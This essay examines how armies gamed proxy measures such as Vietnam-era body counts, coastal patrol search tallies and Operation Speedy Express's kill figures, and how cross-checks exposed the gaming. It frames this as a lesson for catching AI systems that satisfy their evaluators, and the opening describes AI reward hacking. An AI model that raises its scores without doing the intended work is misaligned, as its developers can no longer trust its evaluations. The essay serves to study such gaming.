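# Body counts, readiness ratings and other gamed military measures, and what they suggest about catching AI systems that satisfy their evaluators

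## Why armies measure by proxy, and what it means to notice gaming

Armed forces often judge their units by proxy measures, which are numbers that stand in for goals they cannot measure directly. A count of enemy dead may stand in for progress in a war, or a commander's rating of his own unit for its fitness to fight. Officers whose careers depend on a proxy measure can sometimes game it by raising the number without advancing the goal. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they train and test their systems on scores that stand in for the behaviour they want, and they cannot check everything a system does. When a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking. The developer, like a military headquarters, is the evaluator, the party that sets the measure and judges by it.

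A small example comes from the South Vietnamese navy, which patrolled the coast in 1964 for weapons being shipped to communist insurgents. The navy's American advisers began to judge the patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month, and pressed for more searches. Crews went where fishing boats were close together and quick to search, and neglected waters where they were more likely to meet the enemy. The historian Edwin Moïse recounts this in *The War in Numbers*, drawing on the 2021 memoir of Thoai Hovanky, who commanded the patrols. The account rests on one officer's memory, published more than half a century later, and he had some interest in blaming his advisers.

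The measure was reasonable, because searching fishing boats was part of the job. Enemy supply craft did mingle with the thousands of similar boats that fished and traded along the coast, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Market Time*. A U.S. Coast Guard history gives 1,200 miles of coastline and more than 60,000 junks and sampans. But the monthly count did not record where the crews searched. In February 1965 an American army pilot over Vung Ro Bay noticed an "island" moving across the water, which turned out to be a camouflaged North Vietnamese ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Years of Combat, 1965-1968* reports that later evidence confirmed the enemy had been running a significant infiltration effort by sea since late 1963. The advisers could have watched the number of searches climb all through 1964 without learning anything about this traffic, though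 nobody has shown that the patrols missed it because of the count, and they might well have missed it under any measure.

### Wars without front lines

In a conventional war, commanders can follow their progress on a map. Guerrilla war seldom offers a crucial city to capture, and Moïse thinks it was perhaps inevitable that the United States would rely on statistics in Vietnam instead. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, may have increased that reliance. Early in his career he had worked on the statistical management of air operations in the Second World War, and he liked briefings full of figures. Moïse doubts that McNamara was the whole cause, since military briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left.

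Most of what staffs could count accurately was their own side's efforts, such as the number of strategic hamlets (fortified settlements meant to separate villagers from insurgents) the government had built and the quantity of goods it had handed out. They wanted to know whether the government was gaining strength relative to the insurgency, but they had no comparable figure for that.

Armies also measure for political reasons. Kristian Knus Larsen, in *Substitute for Victory*, argues that political leaders have used performance measurements to show the press and the public that a war is going well, and that military commands have used them partly to keep politicians from interfering. If he is right, the people who read the number may want it to be high as much as the people who report it do. An episode from October 1963 fits his argument. The State Department's intelligence bureau used the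 kind of statistics that McNamara treated as authoritative to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious, Moïse writes, and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. By December McNamara himself admitted that the war was going badly.

### Goodhart's law and three kinds of gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it is used as a target. His own version, in a 1975 article on monetary policy, was narrower. He wrote that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law*.

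The American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011), in a 1970s paper later reprinted, argued that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the work it was meant to monitor. His evidence was, by his own account, mostly anecdotal. In one example, Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its voting and hardly any for its census, yet people there trusted the census and suspected the vote. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to falsify it.

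People can produce the outcome Goodhart's law describes in different ways, and the simplest is a false report. South Vietnamese commanders commonly listed more men on a unit's roster than served in it, and pocketed the pay of the missing soldiers. Moïse writes that no one could really know how many such men there were, but General William Westmoreland, the American commander, guessed that they made up 10 percent of the forces' nominal strength, and the American adviser John Paul Vann guessed 20 percent.

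Selective effort is harder to object to, because every report may be true. The fishing-boat searches are one example. Campbell describes another at an employment office, where managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Similarly, when Soviet planners set targets by weight, nail factories made their largest nails.

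In the worst cases, people damage the goal to raise the number. Campbell cites a study of American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The confessions improved the department's figures, but a guilty man got off lightly and the police stopped looking for whoever had committed the other burglaries. In a war where units are rewarded for their body count, the number of enemy dead they report after an action, the equivalent is killing harmless people and reporting them as enemy dead.

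These categories overlap, since a unit that kills a civilian for the count also has to report him as an enemy, but they are worth separating because different checks catch them. Inspecting the barracks can expose a padded roster. Following the patrol boats would have confirmed every search in the log, so the advisers needed a cross-check, which is a second measure, gathered separately, that should move with the first if the first is true. They could have used weapons found per hundred boats, or reports from agents ashore about what was landing. Where a unit kills civilians, the number of bodies may be correct, so an investigator needs to establish who the dead were.

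### What rewards do to effort

Economists have a standard account of how rewarding one task draws effort away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. In its leading example, the worker is a teacher. Test scores give some information about basic skills but very little about curiosity or clear writing, and critics of pay by test score feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill basic skills.

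In the two-task version, the agent puts effort *t*₁ into the measurable task and *t*₂ into the other. The effort costs the agent *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the principal, who sees only a noisy signal of the first task, *x* = *t*₁ + error. Pay is α*x* + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance. The agent works at each task up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it earns. Raising α therefore draws effort into the measured task, and if the two tasks compete for the same hours, that effort comes out of the other one. The best α turns out to be proportional to

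*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from how the agent's costs interact, is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. So the reward should reflect the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose that each extra hour among the fishing fleet takes half an hour away from a patrol's time in dangerous waters, and that an hour in those waters is worth three times as much. The expression is then 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so the advisers would do better to offer no reward for searches.

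Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part. If the agent can move effort freely between the tasks, they will put all of it into the measured one whenever α is positive, and the principal will get nothing of value. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage. That conclusion depends on their stated assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks. Where that assumption fails, removing the reward also removes the effort, which is presumably what the American advisers feared.

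The paper mentions outright manipulation of the measure only in passing, but a few invented numbers extend the reasoning to it. As an illustration, let an hour of real work add 1 to a unit's score and an hour of padding (writing up things that did not happen) add 3. A headquarters audits with probability *p*, and an audit costs the unit 5 points for each padded hour. A padded hour then brings in 3 − 5*p* on average, and padding pays when

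3 − 5*p* > 1, that is, when *p* is below 0.4.

If a headquarters audits one report in ten, anyone who does this sum and has no scruples about padding will pad their reports. The headquarters could raise the audit rate above 0.4 or increase the penalty. A penalty of 10 points per padded hour lowers the threshold to 0.2, but with a penalty of only 2, padding still brings a net gain on average at every audit rate below 1. The official who sets the audit rate and the penalty may be the unit's own superior, whose record also improves when the unit's number rises. Both *p* and the penalty are then likely to be small. No audit rate would have affected the coastal patrols, because their searches were real.

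An employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model already knows what each kind of work is worth, and uses the signal only to set pay. A wartime commander often does not know this, and uses the same figures both to motivate subordinates and to find out whether the strategy is working. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2015), by Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, models this double use. The two uses interfere with each other. Once the advisers had rewarded searches, a rise in searches could mean that the crews were working harder or that they had found a denser patch of fishing boats, and the monthly total could not show which. This matters little to a commander who is sure of the strategy, but it weakens the evidence that might have changed the mind of one who is unsure.

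A reward can have this effect without involving a number. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr compared American soldiers in two wars. Soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so anyone who wanted to get home had a personal reason to help win. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, so the same wish gave them a reason to stay alive until then. Boettger and Greer replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward which looks perverse may help them do so. The reply has some force for Vietnam, since a fixed tour spread the danger among more people and gave each of them an end to look forward to. It applies less well to the fishing boats, because it is hard to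 think of a second goal that the extra searches served.

### Four stages of noticing

To ask whether an army "noticed" gaming is to ask several questions at once, because a sergeant may know for years what no official document admits. The history of a gamed measure has up to four stages:

1. People in the ranks know about the gaming. The evidence is usually testimony, and much of it dates from long afterwards.
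2. The institution records it, for instance in a survey of officers or in a report by an inspector general, an official who investigates a military organisation from outside the unit concerned.
3. The institution acts, by opening an investigation with consequences, dismissing or punishing people, or ordering units to stop.
4. The institution changes the measure or its rewards. It may drop the number, add a cross-check, or stop promoting people for it.

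A case can stop at any of these points. For example, an army can punish a few offenders but leave the incentive to game the measure in place. The dates also need care, because a memoir is weak evidence of what its author understood at the time, and an official report read only within one office barely counts as a record.

According to Hovanky's memoir, South Vietnamese officers knew about the problem with the coastal patrols. Moïse cites only the memoir for this, and no American document from the period. In March 1965 American and South Vietnamese planners met in Saigon and changed the patrols by setting up a combined operation, Market Time, to watch the coast. But the ship in Vung Ro Bay prompted them to do this, and a change in practice soon after a period of gaming does not by itself show that anyone had noticed the gaming.

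Campbell was most interested in how knowledge gets from the ranks into the record. He wanted researchers to study how corrupted measures come to light and to build those methods into institutions. His clearest case was a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test questions, and an outside evaluator discovered it. In a later trial of the same kind of contract, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Neither the evaluator nor the union stood to gain from higher scores. Such people are hard to find in a chain of command, where each officer's record includes the results of the units below him. Campbell also expected that using several imperfect measures together would help, though he noted that V. Ridgeway, an earlier writer on performance measures, doubted it.

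## The body count in Vietnam

After a fight, American platoons reported a body count of enemy dead, which officers passed up the chain of command to Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters for the war in South Vietnam. Most of the officers who handled the count looked better if it was high.

### Attrition and the crossover point

Washington never let the army launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. Moïse writes that its commanders therefore put much of their hope in attrition, wearing down the communist forces inside South Vietnam faster than the enemy could replace them. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave Westmoreland his goals for the year. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) lists among them a larger share of the population living in secure areas, more base areas closed to the insurgents,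 and enemy losses as high as the enemy's capacity to put men into the field. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". The sum behind it is short:

change in enemy strength = recruits + infiltrators − losses.

Once the enemy lost more troops than it gained through recruitment in the South and infiltration from the North, its forces would shrink, and if they shrank far enough the communist leadership might give up. MACV therefore needed a figure for enemy losses. Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, later wrote that to get one, "enemy bodies had to be counted".

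The strategy assumed that the Americans could raise enemy losses by fighting harder. In January 1967 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, a largely civilian staff under Alain Enthoven, found little evidence that they could. Over the previous year American and allied battalions had nearly doubled their days on operations and armed helicopters had doubled their sorties, yet the enemy's loss rate had hardly changed. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints this analysis with the rest of the office's monthly reports. The likely reason losses held steady, given in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), is that the enemy could limit them by choosing when not to fight. The enemy was also prepared to lose far more men than MACV supposed.

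Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows the problem. American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Vietcong division in Tay Ninh province, and General William DePuy, who ran most of the fighting, was very pleased. But after the first week of November, Daddis writes, the division stopped fighting and withdrew towards Cambodia. When the Americans left, the insurgents came back, and their political hold on the villages was intact, which even an exact count of the dead would not have shown.

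### From a platoon's report to MACV's total

After an action the troops counted the bodies they could find, and their commander radioed the number to the headquarters above, which passed it on. The care they took varied widely. In his account *Myth body counts were falsified*, a veteran recalls that in the units he served with, a senior officer had to verify every report. More than once his unit carried enemy dead out of remote battlefields on the back decks of its tanks so that an officer from battalion or brigade could see them before anyone counted them.

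Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, gave a very different account of his second tour, in 1969-70, when he commanded a battalion as a lieutenant colonel. In an interview reported in Deseret News' *Schwarzkopf says body counts used in Vietnam were a big lie*, he said that people would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he didn't know, they would tell him to make one up because they had to report something. Moïse quotes him as saying that he would eventually tell them 250 to get rid of them.

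Schwarzkopf told this story about twenty years after the events, when he was famous and had nothing to fear from telling it. If he remembered correctly, the false number began with the caller, who should have been checking it but had his own report to complete and could not enter "unknown".

MACV then made an addition of its own. For every 100 known enemy dead it assumed that another 28 men would die of their wounds after leaving the battlefield, or would be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised the 28 to 35. An invented count of 250 would therefore have entered the estimate of enemy losses as

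250 × 1.28 = 320, or, at the later rate, 250 × 1.35 = 337.5, about 338.

The formula had added 70 or 88 imaginary wounded to 250 imaginary dead. A staff officer in Saigon could confirm that the multiplication was correct without discovering that the deaths were imaginary.

An intelligence conference held by the US Pacific Command in early 1967 produced the higher factor, based on a MACV study. The same conference found that the weekly figure for captured enemy had included everyone troops detained, even innocent civilians, and agreed to count only prisoners of war in camps. The staffs could correct a figure downwards when they had camp records to compare it with, but they had no records as good for the wounded. In October 1968 Systems Analysis worked out a factor from captured enemy reports, in which about two men were wounded for each one killed. About 2 percent of the wounded died in hospital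 and another 4.7 percent were permanently disabled, which gives about 14 further losses per 100 dead, well under half of MACV's figure. At that rate Schwarzkopf's 250 would have become 284.

### Why officers inflated the count, and how

MACV pressed unit commanders hard for high counts, and an officer who did not report them damaged his chances of promotion, according to Moïse. Army officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months, and Askonas points out that building roads or support for the government took much longer. The body count was the one measure a commander could reliably raise before his superiors wrote his evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed a similar case, except that here the benefits of the neglected task would also have come after the commander had left.

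Some commanders inflated their counts out of fear as well as ambition. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders sent in false reports to avoid losing their commands. The journalist Deborah Nelson, who studied the Army's war-crimes files, says the body count was used both to measure results and to hand out rewards. The most conspicuous reward went to the commander of the 9th Infantry Division, who received a higher command after his troops reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead in one operation.

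People well below the generals also felt the pressure. In testimony reproduced by Displaced Films, a veteran told Congressman Ronald Dellums's 1971 war crimes hearings about a sign beside the map in an operations centre that read "Happiness is Heavy Contact". He explained that contact with the enemy led to body count, which he believed meant more to commanders than the lives of their own men. He also said headquarters accepted claims of enemy killed even when troops swept the area the next day and found nothing.

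Inventing deaths outright was only one way to inflate the count. Officers estimated where they could not count, and the same bodies could be counted twice. Some units also counted civilians who had died in the crossfire. A commander could do this without lying, because troops often could not tell a guerrilla without a uniform from a farmer. Since only dead guerrillas earned credit, troops had an incentive to count all doubtful cases as guerrillas.

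Hauling bodies out for inspection, as the tank crews did, would not have caught the killing of civilians. On 16 March 1968 soldiers of the Americal Division killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, and the division's journal recorded 128 enemy dead for the day. The Nation's *Colin Powell's Vietnam Fog* reports that an investigator from the MACV inspector general's office visited the division the following year. He told Powell, then the officer in charge of the journals, to search the March 1968 entries for any day with an unusual number of enemy killed, and Powell found the entry. The investigator treated a very high count as a reason for suspicion, which its designers had not intended, but he did so a year after the killings and only once he had a particular month in mind.

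### What the generals said in 1974

The best-known evidence that inflation was widespread comes from a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who was MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966-67 and later became a political scientist. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, from brigadier generals in charge of separate brigades to the four-star officers who ran MACV. He promised them anonymity. *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) dates the mailing to September 1974, after American troops had left and before South Vietnam fell. Kinnard left himself out of the sample, according to his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

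Jones and the 2007 review both give the survey's response rate as 64 percent, while World of Books' blurb for *The War Managers* gives 67 percent. The lower figure is safer, since Jones cites the book by page and the blurb also misdates the survey to 1947. At 64 percent, about 111 generals replied. Kinnard interviewed some of them afterwards, twenty according to the blurb.

Sixty-one percent of those who replied said that body counts were "often inflated". Fifty-five percent called the kill ratio, reported enemy dead divided by one's own dead, a misleading way to estimate progress. In added comments, one respondent called the scale of false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army", and another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. A third said he once had a division commander whose reports he never believed.

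The 61 percent comes to about 68 men. The share among all 173 generals would be 39 percent if every general who didn't reply would have disagreed, and 75 percent if they would all have agreed. Even 39 percent is striking, because the generals' own records rested partly on the counts, and people seldom exaggerate in a direction that embarrasses them. But a general could have ticked "often inflated" with other generals' divisions in mind.

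The survey is much weaker evidence about how large the inflation was, because "often" might mean a little padding in most reports or wild invention in some of them. It also cannot establish what these men believed while they were in command, because by 1974 the war had gone badly and the body count had a terrible reputation, and both may have affected their memories. They were also not especially good judges of the war in general. In the same questionnaire, 57 percent rated the South Vietnamese army adequate, with a better than even chance of holding out, but it collapsed in April 1975.

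The promise of anonymity probably mattered a good deal. *Generals quizzed Vietnam 2nd thoughts* (Weinraub, 1977) reported the findings in September 1977, a month before the book appeared. In October Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him. In 1983 CBS, which Westmoreland was suing for libel, obtained a subpoena for the questionnaires, and Kinnard hired lawyers to resist it. A serving officer writing the same comments in an official report ten years earlier could not have expected such protection.

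### How far wrong was the total?

MACV's overall figure may still have been roughly right. Moïse accepts that exaggeration was common and often wild, but argues that the Americans probably saw fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died. Artillery and aircraft killed men in places that nobody inspected afterwards. Communist units carried off their dead, and disease must have killed a substantial number. He concludes that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false reports.

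Askonas, who draws most of his detail from Daddis's work, puts the error in the American estimates at no more than 15 or 20 percent. He accepts that small infantry patrols inflated their counts, but argues that a larger share of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing, which were assessed more carefully. This is hard to reconcile with Moïse's point that troops could seldom inspect the ground after a bombardment. Askonas also does not give the comparison behind his percentage.

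During the war, the most useful check on the body count was the enemy's own paperwork. American troops captured mess registers, medical reports and soldiers' notebooks, some of which gave both a unit's strength and the number of its men killed. Analysts could use these figures to calculate a monthly death rate and apply it to the whole enemy force. MACV tried this in early 1967 with 70 documents and estimated that about 58,000 enemy troops had been killed in 1966, close to the official body count of 55,524.

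In November 1967 Systems Analysis found that MACV had wrongly treated every document as covering a single month, when many covered longer periods. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 killed in six months, about 1.9 percent a month, but MACV's method made it 11 percent a month. When the analysts corrected this and used a later, fuller estimate of enemy strength, they calculated roughly 44,000 dead from the same 70 documents.

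Two larger studies followed, and Thayer reprints both. The first, in January 1968, estimated from 84 documents that 127,400 enemy had died in action from 1965 to 1967, against a body count of 179,100. The second, in October, used 136 documents and estimated 138,100 deaths from 1965 to the middle of 1968, about half of the official count. That share was lower than in January partly because the analysts now included reports from units that had lost nobody. By the three studies' estimates, the body count was too high by 25 percent, 40 percent and nearly 100 percent.

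These estimates should already include men who died unseen under bombs, because a company clerk struck a dead man off the mess register whether or not an American had seen the body. If the estimates are right, the body count included more false deaths than it missed real combat deaths. Moïse counts deaths from disease as well as unseen combat deaths, however. The January study put deaths from disease at about 20,000 and deaths in hospital from wounds at nearly 6,000. Adding those to the men killed in action gives about 153,000. The body count exceeds that by 17 percent, which happens to fall within Askonas's range. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which deaths the count should be compared with.

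The analysts had little faith in their own numbers. They described some of the November calculations as resting on "a pyramid of unsubstantiated assumptions". Their estimate of total enemy losses, including deserters and the sick, fell from a third above the official figure in January to about half of it in October. The biggest single change was in the guerrilla desertion rate, which seven documents had put at 4.5 percent a month and twelve new ones put at about a tenth of that. Every estimate also depended on MACV's figures for enemy strength, which were too low and would have made the estimated deaths too low as well. The body count was probably higher than the number of men killed in action, but the evidence is too poor to say by how much.

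An error of 15 or 20 percent mattered because the crossover point compared two large numbers that were close together. Official figures put enemy losses for 1967 at about 142,600. MACV estimated that the enemy added about 122,000 recruits and infiltrators that year, a figure that relied on doubling the first half's infiltration to fill a gap in the data for the second half. On paper, the Americans had passed the crossover point. But some 119,000 of the losses came from the body count and the wounded added by formula. If the count was 20 percent too high, total losses fall to about 123,000, and almost all of the margin disappears. At the end of January 1968, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam.

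### How a total can be right while the units are wrong

Suppose that ten battalions each kill 100 of the enemy in a month, but each can find only half of the bodies. Five commanders honestly report 50 each, and the other five invent 100 more and report 150 each. The total is 1,000, which is correct, but the count for every battalion is wrong. Headquarters will promote the five commanders who invented bodies because their counts are higher.

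The next month the enemy avoids battle, and each battalion kills only 60. The honest commanders report the 30 bodies they find. The others, who have a reputation to keep up, still report 150. The reported total falls 10 percent, to 900, while the true total falls 40 percent, to 600. These numbers are invented, but they show why a total that was about right in one period is weak evidence that the measure is reliable. MACV needed to know whether enemy losses were rising or falling, and padding can hide that even when it cancels out an undercount on average.

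Rewarding high body counts also changed what units did, a problem that accurate reporting would not have fixed. Askonas argues that commanders went on unnecessary missions and chased the enemy at the expense of pacification, the effort to bring villages under the government's protection and control. He suggests that the count would have remained a valuable measure if MACV could have gathered it in complete secrecy, but the officers who reported the count were also evaluated on it.

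MACV tracked more than 180 measures, by Askonas's count, including road security, air sorties and weapons losses, and both Askonas and Daddis dispute the common story that it looked only at the body count. Westmoreland knew that the body count had limits. But Daddis finds that few people in the American mission analysed the data for trends, and that MACV never settled which measures mattered most. A second measure works as a cross-check only if somebody compares it with the first and acts on any discrepancy. Captured weapons were an obvious choice for this check, since Moïse considers the early wartime figures for them much more reliable than those for enemy casualties.

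### When the Army noticed

Men in the field knew about the gaming while it was happening, although most of the testimony came later. Schwarzkopf spoke in 1991 about what he saw in 1969-70. The veteran at the Dellums hearings spoke in 1971, during the war. Some senior officers knew too, if the general who never believed his division commander's reports remembered accurately.

By November 1967 the Pentagon had a written warning that body counts might be exaggerated. In the report that corrected MACV's arithmetic, Systems Analysis listed five difficulties with the count. Four were practical, such as jungle, sniper fire and an enemy who recovered his dead. The fifth was that, when a count made a battle look unfavourable, the pressure to estimate and perhaps exaggerate was very strong. The wording was mild, and the same passage credited American forces with vigorous efforts to keep the counts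 honest. The office sent about 350 copies of its report each month to readers including the military departments, Saigon, the CIA and the White House. But the first page stated that the report was not an official publication of the Defense Department, which made it easier to ignore. The uniformed Army made its own record of the problem in the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (June 1970).

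There is much less evidence of action. The investigator who asked Powell for the journals was using the suspicious number to look for a possible massacre. Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, thought the population's security was a better measure than the body count, but Daddis writes that Abrams never revised MACV's metrics. The one clear change to the formula during these years was the increase from 28 to 35, which gave each reported body more weight.

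The American military stopped counting bodies in Vietnam because it left the country. At a 1991 briefing on the Gulf War, reprinted in *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, a reporter noted that Schwarzkopf disliked body counts and asked whether the Iraqi dead would be counted at all. Schwarzkopf answered that there would probably never be an exact count. He also needed one less than Westmoreland had in Vietnam, because his troops had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

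## Operation Speedy Express: one division under body-count pressure

General Julian Ewell received a higher command after his troops reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead. From February 1968 to April 1969 he led the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta, the rice-growing country south of Saigon, where nearly 6 million people lived. The journalist Nick Turse reports in *A My Lai a Month* (2008) that State Department officials had feared a large American force there would kill many civilians. But in late 1968 American officials began rushing to bring more of the delta under the Saigon government's control, and the division supported this effort with Operation Speedy Express. The operation ran from December 1968 to the end of May 1969 and concentrated on Kien Hoa province, a Vietcong stronghold.

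The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons. MACV's summary gave 242 American dead, Turse gives 267, and Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives about 270. The kill ratio was therefore between 40 and 45 to one. Turse puts the usual American ratio at ten to one. Some of the fighting was certainly real, since nearly 2,400 Americans were wounded.

### Running a division by numbers

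Ewell and his chief of staff, Ira Hunt, were enthusiastic about statistics. Ewell had learned some operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and their activities, in an earlier Army job, and Hunt had worked on management planning in the office of the secretary of defense. In *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, Ewell and Hunt (1974) describe their method as a blend of military judgment, data collection and simple problem solving. They applied it to personnel and helicopters as well as to tactics. Some of this work had obvious value. HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, a favourable review of a later book by Hunt, mentions programmes to reduce the harm from booby traps and to deal with immersion foot, which soldiers got from operating in flooded fields. Battalions had little to gain by misreporting cases of immersion foot.

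The division had much more to gain by reporting enemy dead. In their preface, Ewell and Hunt write that analysis seemed to produce sizable improvements in performance and efficiency, but that in many cases they could not determine why the operations had gone so well. One possible factor was that some tactics let troops shoot more people without checking who they were.

Major William Taylor, who served in the division, told Turse that body count was its most important measure of success and that the emphasis came from Ewell. He recalled flying over rice paddies with Hunt when the door gunner suddenly opened fire. Hunt said they had just killed two Vietcong, and he reported the kills. Taylor had seen no weapons and nobody had fired at the helicopter, so he later asked Hunt how he could tell. Hunt replied that the men were wearing black pajamas. When Taylor said he thought farm workers wore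 those too, Hunt told him they didn't in that area.

A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" described the same pressure from below in letters to senior generals in 1970 and 1971. He wrote that troops shot anyone who ran, and that helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran. He also described how officers got around the rules on artillery. The observer directing the guns would refuse to fire into a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander would swear at the company commander over the radio and declare that the unit was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the guns to fire. The sergeant said he was there and there had been no contact.

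Turse identifies the battalion commander in the letters as David Hackworth, who later became one of the division's best-known critics. In a 2002 memoir, Hackworth wrote that Ewell and Hunt's drive for the highest body count in the country had led to the deaths of many innocent civilians. He was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to blame his superiors.

### Fifteen dead for every weapon

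Captured weapons gave the Army a cross-check on these reports. A unit that reported a captured weapon had to hand it in, the sergeant explained, so weapons were much harder to invent than bodies. For Speedy Express the comparison is

10,899 dead ÷ 748 weapons ≈ 14.6 dead per weapon.

Hackworth wrote that no other division in Vietnam captured so few weapons for the number of enemy it claimed to have killed. He added that Hunt once recommended a citation based on a huge kill ratio without mentioning how few weapons were captured. The figure of 14.6 claimed kills per captured weapon may still make the division look better than it should. The sergeant advised investigators to set aside weapons from hidden stores and from big fights with regular Vietcong units, and to look only for dead men who had a weapon with them.

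The Army gave several innocent explanations for recovering so few weapons. Officials told reporters that weapons were hard to recover because the ground was swampy and many of the engagements took place at night or from the air. A MACV spokesman said that many guerrillas had no firearm of their own, and one of the division's officers said that troops had shot men before they could reach their weapons. *Pacification's Deadly Price*, an investigation for *Newsweek* (Buckley, 1972), found the officer's explanation highly implausible. It also found the claim about unarmed guerrillas false, because overwhelming evidence showed that almost all the Vietcong were well armed. The sergeant ridiculed the excuse about water, writing that his unit would report that a weapon had fallen into a canal or paddy at a time of year when many canals and all the paddies were dry. Most of Speedy Express took place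 in the dry season.

If the division did much of its killing from helicopters, we would expect a low weapons count. On 23 March 1969 infantry with air support fought two enemy companies into the night and reported 77 dead and 20 captured weapons, about four dead per weapon. A week later helicopter gunships attacked at night and reported 39 dead and 18 destroyed boats. But a crew that could not land to collect rifles also could not identify the dead, so this explanation for the missing weapons removes most of the grounds for calling those people enemy soldiers.

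Major Edwin Deagle, who had been an aide to Ewell and Hunt before becoming second in command of an infantry battalion, made a statistical study of the division. He found that his battalion, one of ten, had taken 40 percent of the captured weapons. As a rough illustration, apply that share to the 748 weapons and suppose that each battalion accounted for a tenth of the dead:

- Deagle's battalion: 1,090 dead ÷ 299 weapons ≈ 3.6 dead per weapon
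- The other nine together: 9,809 dead ÷ 449 weapons ≈ 21.8 dead per weapon

The battalions' real body counts may have differed a good deal, and helicopter crews made many of the kills. But Deagle's battalion would have needed 40 percent of the dead as well to have the same ratio as the rest. Water and darkness affected every battalion, so they don't easily explain such a gap, although his men may have met better-armed opponents or searched more thoroughly. A good ratio also did not prove that a battalion was careful. A medic in Deagle's battalion told Turse that it was "all about body count" there too.

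The weapons ratio alone cannot show whether the division invented deaths or counted dead civilians. The best evidence on that question comes from the provincial hospital at Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa. Buckley found that the hospital treated 1,882 civilians with war wounds during the operation, 451 of them wounded by Vietcong fire and 1,431 by American fire. In March, when the division claimed over 3,000 enemy dead, the hospital admitted 343 civilians wounded by American fire, compared with an average of about 218 in the other five months. It admitted 25 wounded by Vietcong fire, compared with an average of about 85. The body count and the number of civilians wounded by American fire were therefore both high in March, which is hard to reconcile with a mostly invented body count. However, heavier fighting against real guerrillas in populated country could also produce that pattern.

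The operation also succeeded by measures of pacification. Buckley reports that Vietcong control of Kien Hoa fell from 45 percent to 24 percent, and that the government claimed to have pacified some 120,000 people. But troops could also raise the pacification figure by emptying villages. One elder told Buckley that 5,000 people had lived in his village before 1969 and that no one lived there in 1970.

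### Warnings up the chain of command

Two officers later said they had raised objections with Ewell in person. Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, argued with him about shelling a village from which mortars had fired on the Americans. Deagle worried that pressure on the artillery had worn away most of the safeguards on firing near villages, and told Ewell they would end up killing a lot of civilians. Both men gave these accounts to Turse nearly forty years later, when Ewell's reputation was poor. But their accounts agree, and both men had served in the division.

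Advisers to the South Vietnamese had less reason to protect the division. John Paul Vann, who took charge of pacification in the delta in February 1969, flew on some of the division's night helicopter missions. His deputy later said Vann had found crews using early night-vision equipment to fire at any people, houses or water buffalo they spotted. Askonas writes that pacification leaders were furious because the operation undid years of their work. Yet in April Abrams promoted Ewell to lead II Field Force, then the largest American combat command in the world. Buckley quotes Abrams calling the division's performance "magnificent".

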